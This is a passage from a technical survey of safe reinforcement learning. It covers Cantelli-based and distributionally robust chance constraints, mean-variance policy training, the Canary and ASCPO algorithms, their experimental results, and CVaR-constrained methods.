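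The ratio can also rank policies in the wrong order. A policy with shifted exponential costs and a ratio of 3 violates its limit in 1.83 per cent of episodes, while one with Normal costs and a ratio of 2.5 violates its limit in 0.62 per cent.

*Safety Third* (Pav, 2015) adapts Roy's criterion to non-Normal returns with the Cornish–Fisher expansion, which corrects Normal quantiles for skewness and higher moments. With Normal returns, the result is the Sharpe ratio, a standard measure of return per unit of risk. The expansion's first correction adds (z² − 1)S/6 to the Normal factor z, where S is the skewness. For S = 1 and ε = 0.01, the safety factor rises from 2.33 to about 3.06, and the running example narrowly fails. The method takes little computation and is a compromise between assuming Normality and using a bound that holds for every distribution, but it is an approximation and provides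 no guarantee.

### Guarding against a whole set of distributions

The Cantelli surrogate is a distributionally robust chance constraint. The designer chooses a set of distributions that might be true, called the ambiguity set, and requires P(C > ℓ) ≤ ε under every one of them. Hanasusanto, Roitch and colleagues (2015), in *A distributionally robust perspective on uncertainty quantification and chance constrained programming*, justify this by noting that very different distributions may explain the same historical data. They recommend the smallest ambiguity set that contains the true distribution, at least with high confidence, and keeps the problem solvable, because a larger set may lead the designer to reject safe systems.

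A Chebyshev ambiguity set is the set of all distributions with a given mean and variance. Because Cantelli's bound is tight, the mean-variance surrogate is equivalent to requiring the chance constraint to hold for every distribution in this set. The surrogate is stricter than the original chance constraint only because the set is so large.

The equivalence extends to linear problems with many random inputs. Suppose that the planner who must keep total use of a resource within b knows only the mean vector ā and covariance matrix Σ of the random amounts aᵢ. The robust chance constraint is then exactly

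āᵀx + √((1−ε)/ε) √(xᵀΣx) ≤ b.

Li, Jiang and Mathieu, in *Ambiguous Risk Constraints with Moment and Unimodality Information*, credit this result to El Ghaoui and colleagues (2003), Calafiore and El Ghaoui (2006), and Wagner (2008). The constraint has the same second-order cone form as in the Normal case, so the same solvers handle it. Because Cantelli's k is never negative, the constraint is convex for every ε between 0 and 1, while the Normal version is convex only up to ε = 0.5.

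*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) explains why the one-dimensional bound equals the worst case over all joint distributions of the aᵢ with mean ā and covariance Σ. For a fixed plan x, each of these joint distributions gives total use a mean of āᵀx and a variance of xᵀΣx. Conversely, every distribution on the line with that mean and variance comes from one of them, so the two worst cases are the same. The same argument applies to any risk measure that depends only on the distribution of the loss and that shifts and scales with it. The worst case of such a measure is the mean plus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation, and that multiple is the measure's worst case over distributions with mean 0 and variance 1.

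Hillier's example of a planner with five yes-or-no choices shows how restrictive this guarantee is. With k = 2, which gives a violation probability of 2.3 per cent under the Normal assumption, the planner could say yes to three of the five. Guaranteeing 2.3 per cent for every distribution requires k = 6.55, and then even a single yes violates the constraint.

Another way to avoid assuming a shape for the distribution is to draw many random scenarios and require the plan to work in all of them. This doesn't require the mean and variance. But the standard theorem applies only to convex problems, and the number of scenarios grows with the number of decision variables. For 200 variables, ε = 0.01 and 99 per cent confidence, Nemirovski and Shapiro give the number as 285,063. By the same formula, a policy network with 100,000 weights would need about 142 million scenarios, and the problem would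 not be convex.

### The same formula limits the worst episodes

Unlike the chance constraint, the Cantelli surrogate also limits how bad the unsafe episodes are, because it guarantees that CVaR is at most ℓ.

The proof is short. Suppose that the worst fraction ε of episodes has an average cost of μ + d. The remaining episodes must then average μ − dε/(1−ε) to keep the overall mean at μ. Even if costs did not vary at all within either group, the variance would be

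εd² + (1−ε)(dε/(1−ε))² = d²ε/(1−ε).

The true variance σ² is at least this large, so d is at most σ√((1−ε)/ε). CVaR is therefore at most μ + √((1−ε)/ε) σ, which is the left-hand side of the Cantelli surrogate. A policy with two possible costs reaches this maximum. In the running example with ε = 0.01, its cost is 38 in 99 out of 100 episodes and 239 in the other one.

Zymler, Kuhn and Rustem (2013), in *Distributionally Robust Joint Chance Constraints with Second-Order Moment Information*, proved a more general version for several random inputs with a known mean vector and covariance matrix. The worst-case VaR equals the worst-case CVaR whenever the loss is a concave or quadratic function of those inputs, which includes every linear loss. A designer who knows only the mean and covariance therefore gets the stronger CVaR guarantee without having to tighten the limit. Under the Normal assumption,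 by contrast, moving from VaR to CVaR at ε = 0.01 raises k from 2.33 to 2.67. The equivalence weakens the complaint that Cantelli is over-cautious, at least for designers who care how bad the unsafe episodes are.

The equality can fail for other losses. Zymler and his co-authors take an input ξ with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a loss equal to the larger of ξ − 1 and 4ξ − 4, which rises four times as steeply once ξ passes 1. By Cantelli's inequality, the loss is positive with probability at most one half under every such distribution. Yet if ξ is −2, 0 or 2 with probabilities 1/8, 3/4 and 1/8, the average loss over the worst half is 0.25. The equality is safe to use when μ and σ describe the cost return itself. It may not hold when they describe another quantity, such as a robot's speed, and the cost rises ever more steeply with that quantity.

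### What extra knowledge buys

Since the bound is tight, we can use a smaller k only if we know more about the distribution of the cost return. For example, we might know that it has a single peak, with values becoming steadily less likely on either side. This rules out the policy with costs of 33.3 and 100, whose distribution has two peaks.

The Vysochanskij–Petunin inequality exploits this. In the form given by *Sharp Inequalities of Bienaymé-Chebyshev and Gauß Type for Possibly Asymmetric Intervals* (2022), a single-peaked quantity W satisfies P(|W| ≥ w) ≤ (4/9)E(W²)/w², provided that w is at least √(8/3) times the root mean square of W. This is the result of applying Markov's inequality to W², reduced by a factor of 4/9. Putting it into the proof of Cantelli's inequality, with the same shift u, gives

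P(C − μ ≥ λ) ≤ (4/9) σ²/(σ² + λ²)

when λ is at least 1.29σ. The safety factor becomes √(4/(9ε) − 1), or 6.59 at ε = 0.01. *Chance Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control for Arbitrarily Disturbed LTI Systems* (2023) uses this one-sided bound for collision avoidance, where the expected distance between two moving objects, less a multiple of its standard deviation, has to stay above a minimum.

The table shows what such assumptions do for the running example.

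| What the designer knows | Largest possible violation probability | k at ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean and variance | 10% | 9.95 |
| Also a single peak | 4.4% | 6.59 |
| Also a single peak and symmetry | 2.5% | 4.71 |
| Normal distribution | 0.135% | 2.33 |

*Mean-Covariance Robust Risk Measurement* (Nguyen, Shafiee and colleagues, 2021), a paper on investment portfolios, gives a factor of 2/(3√(2ε)) for symmetric single-peaked distributions. Symmetry is hard to justify for safety costs. A cost return cannot be negative, so if its distribution were symmetric with a mean of 40, it could never exceed 80, and nobody would need a bound for a limit of 100.

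A single-peaked cost distribution is a more plausible assumption, but the example still fails at ε = 0.01. *Extremal cases of distortion risk measures with partial information* (2024) describes the worst such distribution. For this policy, the cost is 33.3 in 13 of every 15 episodes and is spread evenly between 33.3 and 133.3 in the rest. A third of those remaining episodes exceed 100, which is 4.4 per cent of all episodes.

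Assuming a single peak also excludes the cases a designer may fear most. If a crash adds a large lump of cost, crashes create a second peak in the cost distribution, as does a mixture of crowded and empty maps. A small second peak is hard to spot in a few hundred test episodes. The assumption also lowers the factor for CVaR much less, only from 9.95 to about 9.4. Li and colleagues show that the robust chance constraint and the robust CVaR constraint are no longer equivalent once the designer adds this kind of information about the distribution's shape.

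Independence can help far more. If the cost return is a sum of independent terms, each within a known range, *On safe tractable approximations of chance constraints* (Nemirovski, 2012) gives a surrogate based on Hoeffding's inequality with a factor of √(2 ln(1/ε)), which is 3.03 at ε = 0.01 and only 5.26 at ε = 10⁻⁶. However, this factor multiplies the square root of the sum of the squared half-ranges, which can be much larger than σ. The sharper Bernstein approximation bounds the average of an exponential function of the cost and can use each term's mean as well as its range.

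In the clumped example, each of 100 independent blocks has a 4 per cent chance of costing 10. The Hoeffding and Bernstein bounds use only the range of each block's cost, 0 to 10, and its mean, 0.4.

| Limit | True violation probability | Hoeffding | Cantelli | Bernstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.22% | 49% | 9.6% | 3.5% |
| 150 | 0.00024% | 8.9% | 3.1% | 0.0076% |

At a limit of 100, Hoeffding's bound is much worse than Cantelli's because it allows for far more variation than these blocks have. At 150, the Bernstein bound is about 400 times smaller than Cantelli's. Some structure of this kind is probably essential for violation thresholds of one in 100,000 or less, which Nemirovski considers necessary in engineering.

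Nemirovski calls the independence assumption the "actual bottleneck" of the Bernstein approach. It is a severe bottleneck in reinforcement learning, for the same reasons that weaken the central limit argument. Hanasusanto and colleagues point out that mixing two distributions, each with independent components, can produce a distribution whose components are perfectly correlated. Sets of distributions defined by independence are therefore not convex, and they usually lead to intractable problems.

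### Errors in the mean and variance

Cantelli's inequality holds for every distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, but a designer has only estimates of these. Petsagkourakis, Chachuat and del Rio-Chanona (2021), in *Safe Real-Time Optimization using Multi-Fidelity Gaussian Processes*, use the Cantelli surrogate to control chemical processes and warn that errors in these estimates can lead to unsafe designs. They illustrate this by fitting a statistical model called a Gaussian process to noisy samples of the function x sin x. Some of its predictions were so poor that they could not rely on a band of about ten standard deviations to contain the true function 99 per cent of the time. They therefore restrict each step of the optimisation to a region near the data. They also point out that engineers often shrink k to be less cautious, which voids the guarantee.

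Nguyen and colleagues build the estimation error into the bound. They let the true mean and standard deviation lie anywhere within a distance ρ of the estimates. For a single cost return, this is the same 2-Wasserstein distance between Normals that WCSAC uses as its loss, so the condition is (μ − μ̂)² + (σ − σ̂)² ≤ ρ², where μ̂ and σ̂ are the estimates. The largest value of μ + kσ in that region is

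μ̂ + kσ̂ + ρ√(1 + k²).

With Cantelli's k, √(1 + k²) equals 1/√ε. An error of one unit of cost therefore adds 10 to the left-hand side at ε = 0.01 and about 32 at ε = 0.001, while with the Normal k it adds 2.5 and 3.2. The Cantelli surrogate protects against an unknown distribution shape, but it is more sensitive to errors in the moments, so a designer who uses it needs better estimates.

For distributions with tails no heavier than a Normal's, Nguyen and colleagues prove that a radius ρ proportional to 1/√N is enough, where N is the number of samples. They warn against using the ordinary sample mean and covariance when tails are heavy. If the variance is infinite, the inequality gives no bound.

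### Several constraints at once

A robot's designer may want separate limits on collisions, speed and battery use to all hold together with probability at least 1 − ε. The usual method relies on Boole's inequality (also called Bonferroni's), which bounds the probability that at least one of several events happens by the sum of their probabilities. The designer gives each constraint its own threshold εᵢ, chosen so that the thresholds sum to at most ε, and applies a surrogate to each constraint separately. With m constraints, the common choice is ε/m for each.

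How much caution this adds depends on the surrogate. With ten constraints and ε = 0.01, each has a threshold of 0.001. The Normal factor rises from 2.33 to 3.09 and the Hoeffding factor from 3.03 to 3.72, but the Cantelli factor rises from 9.95 to 31.6, because splitting ε among m constraints multiplies Cantelli's k by roughly √m. With a separate chance constraint on each of 1,000 time steps, k would be 316. Constraining the total cost over the episode avoids this increase, which is a good reason to work with the cost return where the task allows it.

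Boole's inequality is nearly tight when violations rarely coincide. Ten independent constraints, each violated with probability 0.001, give a combined probability of 0.996 per cent, just below the 1 per cent allowed. The inequality is loosest when the same episodes violate every constraint. Zymler and colleagues consider constraints that are positive multiples of one another, so that they all fail together. Each could then have the full threshold ε, and splitting ε equally among the m constraints makes each one m times stricter than necessary. This case is relevant in practice, because a robot that skids out of control may well hit something, break its speed limit and drain its battery in the same episode.

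An uneven split can help when some constraints are harder to meet than others, but finding the best one is a non-convex problem that researchers believe is intractable. Zymler and colleagues instead multiply each constraint by a positive weight, take the largest result, and limit its worst-case CVaR. Standard solvers can handle this problem when the constraints are linear and the weights are fixed. With the best weights, the method matches the robust joint chance constraint except in degenerate cases, but searching for the weights and the decision together is again non-convex. When they tested it on controlling a water reservoir, the method did better than Boole splitting.

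## How the worst-case bound is built into training

The Cantelli surrogate requires μ + kσ ≤ ℓ, where k = √((1−ε)/ε). The variance is the main obstacle to training a policy that satisfies this constraint.

### Variance is not a sum over steps

Expected cost adds up step by step, so an agent can judge an action by its immediate cost plus the expected later cost, regardless of what has already happened. Variance doesn't generally add up this way, because an action's effect on it also depends on the costs that came before. For example, if the costs of two steps each have a variance of 1, their total has a variance of 2 when they are independent, 4 when they rise and fall together, and 0 when they cancel out.

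Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, studied the same difficulty for rewards. They point out that someone who receives unexpectedly large rewards early on may then seek losses, because losses bring the total back towards its mean.

A limit on μ + kσ creates the same incentive for costs. A policy that costs 0 in 90% of episodes and 100 in the other 10% has μ = 10 and σ = 30, so at ε = 0.01 the left-hand side of the Cantelli surrogate is about 308. If the agent incurs an unnecessary cost of 50 in every harmless episode, the mean rises to 55, but the standard deviation falls to 15 and the left-hand side drops to 204. With a limit of 250, the wasteful policy passes and the original one fails, although both have a maximum cost of 100. For a policy with two possible costs, this incentive exists whenever the probability of the higher cost exceeds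 ε.

### Adding the running cost to the state

The variance is E[C²] − μ², so a trainer needs the mean of C² as well as the mean of C. The square of a total is not the sum of the squares, but it becomes a sum if the agent keeps track of the running cost y, the cost so far in the episode. A step with cost c takes the running cost from y to y + c. Its square rises from y² to (y + c)², an increase of c² + 2yc. Adding up these increases over the episode gives C². Here is an episode with costs of 1, 3 and 2:

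| Step | Cost c | Running cost y before the step | c² + 2yc |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 9 + 6 = 15 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 + 16 = 20 |
| Total | 6 | | 36 |

The total in the last column is 6². Once y is part of the state, c² + 2yc depends only on the current step, like any ordinary cost, so a critic can learn to predict its sum. The same cost adds more when the episode has already accumulated a high cost. The 2 at the third step adds 20, but it would have added only 4 at the first step. The method also works when later costs are discounted, provided that y sums the discounted costs and the state includes the current discount.

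WCSAC does not need y because its critic learns the variance of future cost for each state and action. It therefore limits the spread of the remaining cost rather than the whole episode's total.

The other term in the variance, μ², cannot be written as a sum of per-step costs within a single episode, because it is the expected product of the cost returns of two independent episodes. A trainer has to handle it separately.

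Knowing the running total also lets an agent do better. In an example by Mannor and Tsitsiklis, the agent can stop with nothing or take a gamble that pays 0 or 1 with equal probability. After the gamble, it can choose a further reward of 0 or 1. The total must have zero variance. If the agent cannot see the result of the gamble, it has to stop with nothing, because any later choice would leave the total uncertain. If it can see the result, it can gamble and then take 1 after a loss or 0 after a win, so the total is always 1.

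Choosing actions at random can also increase the average reward within a variance limit. Suppose that one action always gives a reward of 0, another gives a reward with a mean and variance of 1, and the variance may be at most 0.5. An agent that always picks the same action must pick the first and gets nothing, but one that picks the second 29 per cent of the time meets the limit and gets 0.29 on average. Mannor and Tsitsiklis show that an agent that randomises and sees the time, the state and the total reward so far can do as well as one that remembers its whole history.

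### Finding the best policy is still hard

Even with the running total in the state, mean-variance control is much harder than ordinary reinforcement learning on a known model. Mannor and Tsitsiklis proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether some policy has a mean reward above one threshold and a variance below another. This holds for both deterministic and randomised policies, even when their actions can depend on the full history.

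Their proof uses the well-known hard puzzle of deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. The list 5, 4, 3, 2 can, since 5 + 2 = 4 + 3. They turn the list into a decision problem in which half of all episodes end at once with a total of zero. In the other half, the agent meets each number in turn and chooses whether to gain or lose that amount. The total has zero variance only if the gains and losses always cancel, so a zero-variance policy exists exactly when the list can be split evenly.

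A small change extends the argument to safety costs and to the surrogate. Suppose each number r adds either 2r or nothing to the agent's cost, the short episodes have a cost equal to the sum of the list, and ℓ equals that sum. If the long episodes cost d less than the short ones, the mean falls by d/2, but the standard deviation is also d/2, so μ + kσ exceeds ℓ for any k above 1. Only an even split satisfies the constraint. Deciding whether any policy satisfies the surrogate is therefore NP-hard, for the Cantelli version when ε is below 0.5 and for the Normal version when k exceeds 1.

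The problem is harder still when the policy can't see the running total. Mannor and Tsitsiklis proved that this version stays NP-hard even when all the numbers are small; in their construction, every reward is 1, 0 or −1. For some policies that can see the running total, they give algorithms that are reasonably fast when the rewards are small whole numbers. Fourteen years later, *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) still described the general problem as lacking an efficient method.

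These results matter less in deep reinforcement learning, where practitioners don't expect a neural network to find the best possible policy and are content with steady local improvement. But if training fails to find a policy that satisfies the surrogate, that is only weak evidence that none exists.

### Canary

Canary is the most direct attempt so far to train a neural network against the Cantelli surrogate. Tangri and Calliess first posted it in January 2026 under the name VaR-CPO and revised it in September. It uses the squared form of the surrogate,

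(1/ε − 1)σ² ≤ (ℓ − μ)², together with μ ≤ ℓ.

Squaring removes the square root from σ but also loses the sign of ℓ − μ, so the second condition is necessary. For example, with ε = 0.01 and ℓ = 100, a policy with μ = 160 and σ = 5 satisfies the first condition, because 99 × 25 = 2,475 is less than 60² = 3,600. But nearly all of its episodes are unsafe.

Substituting E[C²] − μ² for σ² and collecting terms turns the first condition into

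(1/ε − 1)E[C²] + 2ℓμ ≤ μ²/ε + ℓ².

The left-hand side is now the expected sum of a per-step cost, (1/ε − 1)(c² + 2yc) + 2ℓc, as in an ordinary CMDP, but the limit on the right-hand side changes with the policy. In the running example, with μ = 40, σ = 20 and ℓ = 100, the left-hand side is 206,000 and the right-hand side is 170,000, so the policy exceeds the limit by 36,000.

Canary takes its updates from constrained policy optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017. CPO collects episodes with the current policy and uses them to predict how a slightly different policy would perform. At each state in the data, it estimates how much more or less cost the new policy's actions would lead to, compared with the current policy's average from that state. This difference is called the advantage. The prediction ignores the fact that the new policy will reach different states,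 so it is reliable only for small changes. CPO therefore keeps the new policy inside a trust region, where its action probabilities differ from the old ones by at most δ on average. (The measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.)

Canary makes three such predictions, for reward, cost and squared cost, each with its own critic. It gets μ² by squaring the prediction for μ. Inside the trust region, it treats the reward and both constraints as linear in the change to the network's weights, which gives a small problem with an exact solution. It then shortens the step, if necessary, until the new policy satisfies the predicted constraints.

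Early in training, no policy inside the trust region may satisfy both conditions. Canary chooses its update by what is within reach:

- If some nearby policy satisfies both conditions, it picks the one with the highest predicted reward.
- If the mean can get below the limit but the Cantelli condition is out of reach, it ignores reward and reduces the violation of the Cantelli condition as far as it can, while keeping the mean at or below ℓ.
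- If even the mean limit is out of reach, it reduces the mean cost as far as it can.

The order matters because a policy whose mean is above the limit can satisfy the squared condition by moving its mean even further above it. The January version switched to a limit on the mean alone whenever μ reached ℓ. The September version always enforces the mean limit.

Tangri and Calliess also apply Cantelli's inequality in the other direction, to bound the probability that an episode is safe. If a policy's mean cost exceeds the limit by more than σ/k, the policy certainly breaks the chance constraint. With σ = 20 and ε = 0.01, that margin is about two units of cost.

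### What the worst-case theorem promises

CPO comes with a bound on how far one update can overshoot a limit on mean cost. Tangri and Calliess extend it to the Cantelli condition. If a is the largest change in expected cost that the new policy's actions cause at any state, b is the same for squared cost, and γ is the discount factor for costs, then after one update

(1/ε − 1)σ² − (ℓ − μ)² ≤ K[(1/ε − 1)b + 2ℓa + (2a/ε)(μ₀ + a/(1 − γ))],

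where μ₀ is the mean before the update and K = √(2δ) γ/(1 − γ)².

A smaller trust region tightens the bound, but it is still very loose in the running example. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, K is about 1,400. Even if a is only one unit of cost and the squared-cost term is left out, the right-hand side is about 39 million, while the policy that clearly fails the condition does so by only 36,000. The theorem therefore limits the violation but does not keep it small.

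Tangri and Calliess acknowledge that the theorem leaves out errors in the estimated moments and advantages, and that the bound grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Their experiments use undiscounted costs (γ = 1), which makes the bound infinite, so any evidence that Canary keeps policies safe during training has to come from the experimental results.

### Less noise in the estimates

Tangri and Calliess have a better argument for the two moments, which is that a trainer can estimate them from far more of its data. Only episodes above the limit add anything to a count of violations. Only the worst fraction ε adds anything to an estimate of CVaR beyond the quantile where that fraction begins. Every episode with any cost at all contributes to the averages of C and C². For a batch of 1,000 episodes with ε = 0.01 and a violation probability p of 0.005, the expected numbers are:

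| What the trainer estimates | Episodes that contribute | Expected number |
|---|---|---|
| Violation probability | Those above the limit | 5 |
| CVaR | The worst fraction ε | 10 |
| Mean and mean square | Those with any cost | 1,000, if every episode has some |

The relative variance of each estimate scales as 1/(pN) for the violation probability p, 1/(εN) for CVaR, and 1/(fN) for the two moments, where N is the number of episodes and f is the fraction with any cost. These rates apply to both the constraint's value and the gradient used in training. As ε gets smaller, the first two variances increase, while the third stays the same.

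Estimating the Cantelli condition can take far fewer episodes than counting violations. If the running example's cost return is Normal, estimating the gap between the condition's two sides with a standard error of a tenth of the gap takes about 240 episodes at ε = 0.01 and about 200 at ε = 0.0001. Counting violations that rare takes thousands of episodes, or even a million. Tangri and Calliess measured the noise over 30 training seeds in IcyLake, a small grid task. As ε fell, the noise rose for the indicator and CVaR but stayed flat for the Cantelli condition.

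The argument holds only if costs are dense, meaning that f is larger than ε. If a robot incurs a cost only in rare collisions, the moments depend on the same few episodes as the other estimates, and the advantage disappears.

Even when costs are dense, their moments can be hard to estimate. The proof also assumes that E[C⁴] is at most a fixed multiple of the square of E[C²], and the larger this multiple is, the more episodes the estimate can require. Suppose a policy has a cost of 1,000 in one episode out of every 1,000 and a cost of 1 in the rest. Every episode has some cost, so f = 1, but nearly all of the mean square comes from the rare episode. The multiple is then about 1,000, and estimating the mean square with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about 100,000 episodes. The moments are easy to estimate only when ordinary episodes show how much the cost varies, because otherwise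 the trainer has to run enough episodes to observe the rare disasters that cause the variance.

The comparison of constraint values also excludes policies very close to the edge of their constraint, because the value there is near zero and the relative error is huge for every method. Training that maximizes reward will often produce such policies, but the result for gradients does include them.

### Results on three tasks

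Tangri and Calliess tested Canary with ε = 0.02, which makes Cantelli's k equal to 7. In EcoAnt, a simulated four-legged robot runs forwards and its cost is the energy it uses, with a limit of 150. In PointGoal, which they rebuilt from Safety-Gymnasium, a robot heads for a target among hazards, with a cost limit of 100. In IcyLake, an agent crosses a four-by-four grid and incurs a cost of one for each visit to an icy tile, with a limit of 5.5.

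They compared the method with four others. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) does not account for safety. CPO limits the violation indicator directly. CPPO adds a penalty for excess CVaR to PPO, and CVaR-CPO limits CVaR inside a trust region, using a critic that learns the whole distribution of costs. They ran each method with 30 seeds per task. The table gives averages over the second half of training, and a seed counts as safe if its average violation probability over that period was at most 2 per cent.

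| Task | Method | Violation probability | Safe seeds | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | Canary | 0.2% | 100% | 81 |
| | PPO | 69.4% | 0% | 1,321 |
| | CPO | 3.0% | 0% | 203 |
| | CPPO | 4.8% | 3% | 48 |
| | CVaR-CPO | 3.8% | 0% | 123 |
| PointGoal | Canary | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |
| | PPO | 51.2% | 0% | 69.0 |
| | CPO | 6.0% | 0% | 12.1 |
| | CPPO | 4.5% | 47% | 7.3 |
| | CVaR-CPO | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 |
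| IcyLake | Canary | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 |
| | PPO | 30.8% | 0% | 1.0 |
| | CPO | 4.1% | 7% | 0.96 |
| | CPPO | 35.4% | 0% | 1.0 |
| | CVaR-CPO | 2.0% | 53% | 0.93 |

Canary had the lowest violation probability on every task, and no method had more safe seeds. The comparison favoured CPPO in one respect, because Tangri and Calliess tuned only CPPO and ran Canary with CPO's default trust region. On IcyLake, all 12 CPPO settings they tried still had final violation probabilities between 32 and 37 per cent. This later, larger experiment had less favourable results than the January version of the paper, which reported zero violations during training in feasible environments.

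The reason Canary did well is less clear. Its estimates may be less noisy, or it may have done well only because it aims for a much lower violation probability. Tangri and Calliess measured how much each policy's violation probability varied late in training, after subtracting sampling noise. On EcoAnt the standard deviation was 0.14 percentage points for Canary, 0.42 for CPO and 1.68 for CVaR-CPO, but Canary's violation probability averaged only 0.2 per cent, so it had little room to vary. On IcyLake, where Canary and CVaR-CPO had similar violation probabilities, the standard deviations were 0.71 and 0.75 percentage points.

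Giving every method the same ε also favours the most cautious surrogate. CPO missed the EcoAnt threshold by one percentage point while earning two and a half times Canary's reward. With a target of 1 per cent, CPO might have stayed below 2 per cent and kept some of that lead. The experiment shows that Canary usually keeps violations within the stated ε without further tuning. In two of the three tasks, however, its policies never satisfied the Cantelli condition, and assuming a Normal tail would have badly underestimated their violations.

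### Limiting the worst step

Some designers care more about the worst moment of an episode than about its total cost. A car that comes within a few centimetres of a pedestrian has failed, however safely it drove for the rest of the trip. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024) applies the worst-case bound to the largest cost of any single step. Its algorithm, ASCPO, also adds an entry to the state, the largest cost so far. Each step then counts only for the amount by which it raises that maximum. For step costs of 1, 3 and 2, the increases are 1, 2 and 0, which add up to the maximum of 3.

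ASCPO requires m + kV ≤ w, where m and V are the mean and variance of the worst step cost and w is its limit. This looks like the usual surrogate, but it contains the variance where the standard deviation should be. Putting a margin of kV into Cantelli's inequality gives

P(worst step cost ≥ m + kV) ≤ V/(V + k²V²) = 1/(1 + k²V).

The guarantee now depends on V as well as k. In units of the standard deviation, the margin is k√V, so it shrinks as the policy becomes more consistent. With k = 10:

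| Variance V | Margin kV | Margin in standard deviations | Guaranteed confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 20 | 99.75% |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 5 | 96.2% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 1% |

To state one confidence level for all policies, Zhao and colleagues assume that the variance never falls below some positive minimum ψ, which gives a confidence of 1 − 1/(k²ψ + 1). Nobody knows ψ in advance, and the constraint pushes the variance down. If the network can represent a policy whose worst-step cost is always the same, such as one that never touches a hazard, then ψ is zero and so is the guaranteed confidence. Measuring cost in centimetres instead of metres also changes the constraint for a given k, because it multiplies the mean by 100 and the variance by 10,000. Canary's squared condition also avoids the square root, but it keeps the usual meaning of k.

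The variance is also hard to predict for a policy the agent has not yet tried. Zhao and colleagues split it into the average variance among episodes with the same starting state and the variance of the averages across starting states. They bound each part for policies near the current one and prove that every update keeps the guarantee. In their implementation, they replace two terms in these bounds with hand-tuned constants and use averages instead of some maxima over states, because the exact values were too unstable. These changes make training practical, but the proof no longer covers the algorithm they ran.

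ASCPO was tested against 11 other algorithms on 19 simulated navigation tasks with seven kinds of robot. It brought costs close to zero faster than the others on most of the tasks shown in detail, and had the best overall score by a wide margin. That score averages three ratios that compare each algorithm with an unconstrained method, and two of them divide by the algorithm's own cost. When costs are close to zero, a small difference in cost can therefore outweigh a large difference in reward.

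The experiments also set the cost limit to zero for every safe method. If costs cannot be negative, a mean cost of zero implies that every episode has zero cost, so adding the variance term does not exclude any more policies. The term may have helped the robots learn faster, but we cannot tell from these tests whether k achieves the confidence level given by the formula.

### Cantelli margins in process control

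Chemical engineers used the bound in reinforcement learning before either of these algorithms appeared. *Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control* (Mowbray, Petsagkourakis and colleagues, 2021) trains a controller for a fermentation process. Experiments on a real plant are expensive and risky, so the controller learns on a Gaussian process, a statistical model fitted to plant data that predicts the next state along with a variance. The controller must satisfy several limits jointly throughout the batch with probability at least 1 − α.

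The method divides α equally among the limits, as in Boole's inequality, and moves each limit inwards by k times the predicted standard deviation, where k comes from Cantelli's inequality. Training penalises the controller for crossing a tightened limit and for entering regions where the model is uncertain. The second penalty stops the controller from exploiting errors in the model.

The margins alone do not guarantee the joint constraint, because the method divides α among the limits but not among the time steps. With two limits and α = 0.05, each limit gets a threshold of 0.025 and a k of 6.2. Over ten time steps, Boole's inequality guarantees only that the probability of at least one violation is at most 50 per cent.

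Mowbray and colleagues describe controllers with full Cantelli margins as "overly-conservative", so they multiply each margin by a factor between 0 and 1. An automatic search picks the factors that give the desired probability of staying within all the limits in simulation. Shrinking the margins gives up the guarantee, as any reduction in k does, so the controller's safety depends on how well the simulated batches match the real ones.

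## The case for measuring the tail directly

A limit on μ + kσ depends only on the mean and standard deviation of the cost, and policies that share both can differ greatly in how often they break the cost limit. A policy that costs 20 in half of its episodes and 60 in the other half has a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 20, and it never exceeds a limit of 100. With the same mean and standard deviation, a policy with Normal costs exceeds 100 in 0.135 per cent of episodes, and the worst possible policy does so in almost 10 per cent. Some researchers therefore measure the tail directly and train on the worst episodes, a learned quantile, a fitted tail or the violation probability itself. These constraints are closer to what the designer cares about, but they require estimates from events that the training is meant to make rare.

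### Limiting the average of the worst episodes

Many of these researchers limit CVaR. To compute it directly, a trainer first has to find the quantile where the worst fraction ε of episodes begins, and that quantile moves whenever the policy changes. Rockafellar and Uryasev gave a more convenient formula in 2000:

CVaR = min over ν of { ν + (1/ε) E[max(C − ν, 0)] }.

The minimum occurs when ν equals VaR. For the policy that costs 0 in 90 per cent of episodes and 100 in the rest, with ε = 0.20, the expression equals 50 + 0.5ν when ν is between 0 and 100. Its minimum is 50, which is the policy's CVaR, and occurs at ν = 0, which is the policy's VaR. Any other ν gives a higher value, so training with a poor guess for ν overestimates the risk.

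The formula turns the constraint into an ordinary expected cost, with one extra number, ν, to learn. With the running cost included in the state, the agent incurs no penalty until that cost reaches ν, and then a penalty of 1/ε for every further unit, which is 100 at ε = 0.01. The trainer raises ν when more than a fraction ε of episodes exceed it and lowers it otherwise. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues built several algorithms on this formula in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2018) and proved that they converge to locally optimal policies. In *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Jung, Cho and colleagues object that the method needs too much data because it collects many complete episodes for each update.

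A learned critic can make better use of the data. In *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026) train a cost critic that returns any requested quantile of future cost, and they estimate CVaR by averaging quantiles at levels drawn at random between 1 − ε and 1. They prove that if the learned quantiles have a root-mean-square error of δ, the error in CVaR is at most δ/√ε. At ε = 0.01, the CVaR error can therefore be up to ten times the quantile error, about the same magnification as the Cantelli surrogate applies to errors in the moments.

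To limit the harm from critic errors, they adjust the multiplier using the worst of the agent's recent episodes instead of the critic's estimate. At ε = 0.01, however, the worst 1% of a window of 100 recent episodes is a single episode. Their algorithm had the lowest average episode cost on seven of ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks, but averages are weak evidence about the tail.

### Holding a quantile at the limit

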